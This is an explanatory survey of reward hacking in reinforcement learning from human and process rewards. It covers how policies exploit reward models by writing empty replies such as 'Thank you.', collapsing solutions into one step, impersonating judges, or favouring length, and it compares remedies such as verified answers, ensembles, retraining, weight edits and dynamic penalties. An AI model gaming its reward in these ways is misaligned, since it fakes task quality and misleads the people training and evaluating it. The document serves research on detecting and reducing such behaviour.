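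Padding a response no longer increases its reward, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. An extra step can lower the minimum, however, so the policy can now gain reward by writing less. In the example, stopping after step 4 would raise the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. The policies hacked the reward this way at step 270, writing "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether anything follows.

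Gadetsky and colleagues used the same training method and found a subtler form of reward hacking. One of their policies wrote a single correct step and stopped. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that the absolute value gives two cases, listed them and left them unsolved. The reward model scored this 0.99. That score is correct for the step itself, and a reward model trained on unlimited step labels would presumably give the same one, because labels on single steps don't record that the solution ends there.

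The algorithm that trains the policy can cause a similar collapse to one step. Policy training usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that only better-than-average answers gain probability. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at every step, answers with more steps lost more. With a baseline of 0.1 per step, for example, a two-step answer that earns 0.8 would end up with 0.6, while an eight-step answer that earns the same would end up with zero. Their policy learned to write everything as one very long step until they changed the baseline.

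### Verified answers on a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues' main remedy is to check final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and add the result to the process reward. In their experiments, this kept training about as stable as checking every answer. But when they doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct. The process reward model did not catch these answers either, which the researchers attribute to its training data containing no such repetition.

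Gadetsky and colleagues copied the 10% recipe, ran each combination with three random seeds, and found that the recipe did not necessarily delay hacking. With a reward model trained on human labels, hacking eventually occurred with every policy they tried, even with the checks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it began earlier with the checks than without them.

A rough calculation suggests that checking final answers on a tenth of the problems may be too little to discourage empty answers. Empty answers earned about 0.65 from that reward model. A correct final answer earns one extra point on the checked problems, so a policy that is right 70% of the time gains 0.07 on average across all problems. Honest solutions would therefore need a process reward above 0.58 to score higher than empty ones. Whether the checks are enough depends on how highly the reward model scores empty answers,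 which could explain why the two groups got different results.

### The same solutions with different labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also provide the best evidence that labels affect hacking when the amount of data stays fixed. They trained two reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter language model on the same PRM800K solutions, one using the human labels and the other using their unsupervised method. For a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose policy, hacking began around iteration 30 with the human-labelled reward model and around iteration 100 with the unsupervised one. Two policies specialised in mathematics completed all 532 iterations with the unsupervised reward model and showed no sign of hacking. With the human-labelled one, the larger policy collapsed within 50 iterations and the smaller after several hundred.

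The two reward models differ in both their training procedure and their labels. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers had the unsupervised model label the solutions, then trained a third reward model on those labels with the ordinary supervised procedure. A policy optimised against this third model still hacked the reward, but it did so by packing a full solution into one long step, which is much less harmful than writing nothing. The researchers conclude that the type of hack depends mainly on the pattern of labels. This result is surprising because the human labels are presumably more accurate, and the researchers say they have not fully explained it. They tried the third model on only one policy.

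### Reward models that keep learning

All of these mathematics experiments use a fixed reward model, so an exploit keeps earning reward once the policy has found it. Cheng and colleagues call retraining the reward model alongside the policy essential, and Rahman and colleagues suggest it for future work. A method called PRIME does this at every update. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME needs no step labels because it learns only from whether each final answer is correct.

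PRIME builds on the idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) of using a second language model as the reward model. If π_φ is this model and π_ref a fixed reference, the score of a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log(π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms for the tokens in one step gives a score for that step. Training raises the total for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers each prompt several times, a program checks the answers, and the results are used to update the reward model. If the policy starts writing "Thank you.", the next update lowers the score of that response.

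PRIME is hard to use as evidence about data quantity for three reasons. First, the number of labels grows throughout training, but they come from the current policy, so the effects of quantity and freshness are mixed. Second, PRIME also adds the checked result directly to the policy's reward, which discourages hacking regardless of what the reward model has learned. Third, the labels constrain only the total of the step scores, so a reward model can fit them well and still credit the wrong step. For example, two steps that score 3 and −1 have the same total as two that score −1 and 3. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection that the reward model learns from complete answers but then has to score partial ones.

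PRIME also needs results that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts its approach to agents by learning from comparisons of two attempts at the same task, and measures scores relative to the most recent policy instead of a fixed one.

Benchmark results don't show an advantage for continually updating the reward model. Cheng and colleagues list an average of 48.9% for a PRIME-trained policy and 49.3% for their own policy trained with a fixed process reward model alone. But the training recipes differ, and they took their own score from the best saved checkpoint, so it wouldn't reflect any later collapse.

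### How far the evidence goes on quantity

The evidence is better for reward models that score whole answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reused Coste and colleagues' set-up with best-of-n and again found hacking more apparent when the proxy had less training data. Some of the benefit of more data should carry over to models that score single steps, particularly where the labels come from a few noisy rollouts, as in AgentPRM.

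More step-level data may delay reward hacking less than the gains in accuracy suggest, because overrated steps can do more harm than underrated ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the exponential weighting of scores under a KL penalty makes the policy very sensitive to overrated steps. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 raises its probability relative to the alternatives by a factor of about 150. Underrating a correct step by the same amount does less harm if the policy has another correct step available. A larger dataset could therefore greatly improve average accuracy and still leave the few overrated steps that the policy will find.

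Such exploits may also spread easily. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which varied only the policy's data, concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more readily than learning to solve the problems. The paper warns that a fairly small number of exploitable prompts could affect behaviour on many others.

To measure the effect of data quantity, researchers would have to repeat Gao and colleagues' data experiment with process reward models, keeping the rule for combining scores fixed. They would also need repeated runs. Gadetsky and colleagues saw hacking begin anywhere from iteration 30 to several hundred with the same reward model, depending on the policy, and Choudhury's two runs with 10,000 rollouts developed quite differently. With that much variation, comparing a single run at each of two data sizes could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

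## Which errors remain after more data, and what else reduces them

A reward model's scores contain random errors, which would change with another sample of labels, and systematic errors, which would recur with every such sample. Suppose people who see two equally good answers choose the longer one 55% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the longer answers' share of wins would typically differ from 55% by about five percentage points, so a reward model might learn the preference, miss it or learn the opposite one. In 10,000 comparisons, the share would typically differ by about half a point, and the reward model would learn the preference almost exactly.

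With M comparisons, the average squared error of the scores is roughly

V/M + b²,

where V measures the noise from sampling and b is the shared bias. With invented values of V = 2,500 and b² = 0.04, the error is 0.29 at 10,000 comparisons, 0.065 at 100,000 and 0.0425 at a million. The first tenfold increase removes more than three quarters of the error and the second about a third. A third would remove only 5%, because nearly everything left is bias.

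Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, because the test labels share it. If the labels favour the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a reward model that always prefers the longer one scores 55% on such pairs, while an unbiased one scores 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.20 points. But with the KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 that Zhai and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55.

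A reward that is a written rule has no sampling error, so any errors in it are systematic. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One rule scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. When a 2-billion-parameter policy was trained with this rule, a much larger model acting as judge classified 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking. The figure was 25.5% with a second rule that also compared responses with a reference answer. It rose slightly to 27.7% with a third rule that added a keyword check for visual evidence, apparently because the policy could exploit the keywords too. A 32-billion-parameter policy hacked the first rule less often (18.3%), but the judge still rated 54.9% of its responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

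### Retraining on discovered exploits

Labels that target a systematic error might remove it when more labels of the same kind don't. Baldo and colleagues tested this on their counselling reward model, trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. During an earlier training run, a language model read the policy's replies and listed 20 kinds of behaviour that the reward model seemed to overrate. They included asking several questions at once, restating the client's words at length and explaining the neuroscience of an exercise to someone who hadn't asked.

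The researchers built new training comparisons from that run's replies. Each preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviours and had scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one of the behaviours. The researchers added these comparisons, about 15,000 in total, to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

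Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new reward model at first improved on the counselling benchmark, but its score then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The policy had overoptimised again, even though the reward model had 50% more training data and the additions targeted its known faults.

Several of the 15 exploits the language model listed in the second run are the same or nearly the same as ones in the first list of 20, although Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different. Asking several questions in one reply appears in both lists under the same name, and the second list also includes long restatements of the client's words, menus of possible answers and unrequested clinical explanations. The researchers don't report how common these were in each run, so the retraining may have made them rarer.

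Some of the new exploits are nearly the opposite of the old ones. One is a reply of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", and another is a generic sign-off. Most of the original 20 behaviours made replies longer, so the new comparisons probably trained the reward model to favour short replies, and the policy's replies became too short. Comparisons meant to correct a fault can introduce a new bias if the preferred and rejected replies also differ in some other way.

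The experiment is a hard test for retraining in some respects. The old reward model helped to choose the preferred replies, so they may contain exploits that were not yet on the list. Language models and the old reward model, rather than psychologists, labelled the new comparisons. The experiment had no control with 15,000 extra ordinary comparisons, which would have shown whether the targeted ones helped more. The researchers also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that gold reward improved over several rounds of retraining, although some overoptimisation remained after four.

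### Eight reward models and thirteen exploits

The same reward model can resist one exploit almost perfectly and fail badly on another. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one that uses a particular exploit. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers for these pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers in this group were on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so a preference for length can't explain most failures there. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of whether judges notice that a polished answer ignores the instructions.

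Eight openly available reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 held-out test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows results for six of these models on three of the thirteen exploits.

| Reward model | All pairs | Invented legal sources | Caveats removed | Answer to a different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.5 | 33.9 | 71.4 | 58.2 |
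| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 70.0 | 93.5 | 74.3 | 58.2 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 74.1 | 43.5 | 21.4 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| Skywork, older series, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 90.3 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 79.9 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

The GRM model's accuracy averaged 74.1% but varied widely with the type of flaw. It chose the sound answer in every pair where the flawed one reversed the burden of proof, and in only 21.4% of pairs where the flawed one left out words such as "likely" and "generally".

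Liu and colleagues don't list how much data each reward model was trained on, but the two Skywork-V2 models come from the project that curated 26 million comparisons. The smaller one still preferred answers with invented legal sources about two thirds of the time. The larger one beat GRM, which is built on the same language model, by almost nine points on average, but was seven points worse at rejecting answers to a different question. The older Skywork model, which predates the 26 million comparisons, had the highest average of all. These models also differ in size, starting model, training method and data content, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of data quantity. It does show that a very large dataset can leave particular exploits uncorrected, at least in a small model.

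Instead of collecting more data, Liu and colleagues edited the reward models directly. The score is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. For each exploit they targeted, they took the training pairs that had fooled the reward model and averaged the difference in features between the flawed and the sound answer. Scaled to length one, this average is a direction v. With a single direction, the new weights are

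w − α(w·v)v,

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, moving along v no longer changes the score. The researchers used values between 1.1 and 2.5, which turn the old preference into a penalty. If the exploit had added 0.4 points, for example, an edit with α = 1.25 makes it subtract 0.1.

The edit needed few examples. The training split has 157 pairs, or about 20 per exploit, and some directions came from as few as three pairs that had fooled the reward model. On the three or four exploits targeted in each model, the edit raised the average share of sound choices from 62% to 86%. (These averages are calculated from the results table. The paper's text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points.) On the remaining exploits, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

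Fine-tuning on the same 157 pairs, mixed with 785 ordinary comparisons, reached only 70% on the targeted exploits. But the fine-tuning was light and froze the final weights w, which the edit changes. More thorough retraining might have closed some of the gap.

The edit's success shows that these models already had the useful features but the final weights combined them badly. Removing only a general direction for length and polish did not help on average, so the exploits involve more than style. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the edited models, though. A policy might find other exploits, as one did after Baldo and colleagues' retraining.

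### Why equal accuracy need not mean equal usefulness

Accuracy counts every comparison equally, whereas optimisation concentrates on the responses with the highest scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an exploit that the reward model always overrates. About 0.2% of comparisons will include such a response, so correcting the error can raise accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one for 63% of prompts and may well select it. The 0.13-point change in Baldo and colleagues' experiment is therefore almost no evidence of whether the retraining removed what it targeted. Accuracy on a separate set of exploit comparisons would have been more informative.

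Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Imagine a policy that gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and let Δ be A's lead in score. If the policy sets p = σ(θ), the rate at which its expected reward rises with θ is

p(1 − p)Δ.

This is the strength of the push towards A in basic policy-gradient training. Suppose two reward models both rank the responses to two prompts correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. The first model separates the responses by one point on each prompt, while the second separates them by one point on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. With p = 0.5, the push on the second prompt is 0.25 with the first model and 0.0025 with the second, so a policy trained with the second model would learn almost nothing about that prompt.

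Dividing the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation would correct the imbalance between prompts, whereas multiplying all the scores by 100 would not. But the division also magnifies meaningless differences, as Rahman and colleagues saw when their policies split solutions into trivial steps.

The formula also depends on the policy. If the policy gives the better response only 1% of the time, the push is about a twenty-fifth as strong as at 50%. A reward model can therefore be very useful for training one policy and less useful for another, even if it is equally accurate for both. More data may widen the gaps between scores as well as correct their order, but a test that counts only correct rankings can't measure the wider gaps.

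### Larger reward models and ensembles

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons at 90,000 and varied the proxy reward model's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, only β, which controls the decline in gold reward, fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy improved the policy mostly by delaying that decline.

Gao and colleagues do not say how many comparisons a given increase in parameters can replace, and their gold labels contain none of the systematic errors that people share. A larger reward model trained on human labels would presumably learn those errors more accurately.

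The effect of model size also varies by exploit. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter one by ten points across the HARVE benchmark, but it scored lower on answers padded with irrelevant citations (79.1% versus 95.5%) and legal jargon (75.4% versus 81.2%).

Several reward models can also be combined into an ensemble. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

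- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five scores for a response are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. One proxy seems to have overrated it. The mean is 1.4, so the policy still gains from the error. The lowest score is 0.9, and the third rule with λ = 0.5 gives about 1.08.

Coste and colleagues found that, under best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models improved final gold reward by about 30% over single proxies when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. When they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised variance between its members' scores, they saw no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger datasets and larger proxies, so a developer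 can combine all three.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without clearly lowering the gold reward. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final performance. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, since it did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty therefore seems more useful alongside an ensemble than as a replacement for one.

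Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. If all five proxies give a bad response a score of 3.0, the mean and the lowest score are both 3.0 and the variance is zero. Coste and colleagues' proxies share training data and a pre-trained model, so they will also share many of the errors these cause. Training each proxy on a different part of the data would expose more of the sampling error, but the researchers rejected this because each proxy would have less to learn from. Splitting the data also wouldn't expose a bias common to all the labels. Choudhury's reward models were trained on separate parts of the data, and their scores for the policy all kept rising as it hacked.

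Ensembles would probably work less well with human labels than they did in the tests, because the proxies' scores differ more when labels are flipped at random than when all the labels share a preference.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties for exploits as the policy develops them. Their method, Dynalize, works in four steps:

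1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt.
2. It describes at most one new fault that the higher-scoring responses share. The fault must appear for at least two prompts, and a second check discards any that an existing penalty already covers.
3. A smaller language model checks every response against all the current penalties.
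4. The program drops a penalty once no response in a batch triggers it.

The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty triggered. A counselling reply that scores 1.0 but triggers three penalties receives a reward of −0.5.

The table compares policies trained with and without the penalties. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the story benchmark.

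| Task and reward | Best score during training | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised both the best and the final scores and reduced the decline between them, but did not eliminate it. They also lowered the proxy reward, as we would expect if some of that reward had come from exploits. Without penalties, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the listed behaviours by the end, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

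The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, so its ratings could have favoured the method. To check this, the researchers had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the penalised policy led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with the original judge.

The method can act only once an exploit is common enough to appear in a sample of 32 responses. For example, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew as fast as it did without penalties until the language model wrote a penalty for it. The method also works only if the language model recognises the exploit as a fault, so a bias that it shares with the human labellers would probably survive. Checking every response makes training more expensive. The experiments don't compare the penalties with an ensemble or a larger reward model,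 so we can't tell which would help most at the same cost.

A related approach trains a critic together with the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the policy solves mathematics problems, a second copy with the same weights argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker language model acts as judge. The judge's verdict is the reward. The judge is never updated, so the policy can still find its errors. Without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic by 30% of the way through training. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on checked answers gave 77.3%.

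Hacking may have started later partly because optimisation was slower. The learning rate with a critic was a quarter of the rate without one, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The higher peak is harder to explain this way. Systematic error also affected the critic. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

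### The number of reinforcement-learning prompts

The number of prompts used to train the policy can affect reward hacking even when the reward model stays the same. In an experiment from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cutting the policy's prompts to a random 20% sped up reward hacking along with the rest of training. The paper shows these results only as curves. With the other settings fixed, the policy also sees each prompt about five times as often for the same amount of training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of less variety and more repetition.

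A much larger increase in prompts did not improve the policy's test scores at ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million. The scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then gradually declined.

The reward model's scores on the new prompts suggest why. The model compared each response with a reference answer and gave it a score above 0.5 if it judged the response to be better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were reward hacking and were worse than the references. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

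Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, added them to the original million, and began training with code and mathematics, where checks are harder to exploit. The resulting model scored 1.1 points higher on one of the team's test sets than a model trained on the original prompts. Because the team made both changes together, the gain can't be credited to the selection of prompts alone.

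The two results don't necessarily conflict. Making a small prompt set five times larger reduces repetition, but a policy with a million prompts may already repeat few of them before its scores peak. The rewards also differ: the debate study used an untrained language model as judge, while ByteDance combined a trained reward model with automatic checks. Neither experiment changed the number of judgements behind the reward. More prompts give the policy more situations to practise on, but if the reward model overrates the same kind of response in all of them, the policy also gets more practice at exploiting that error.
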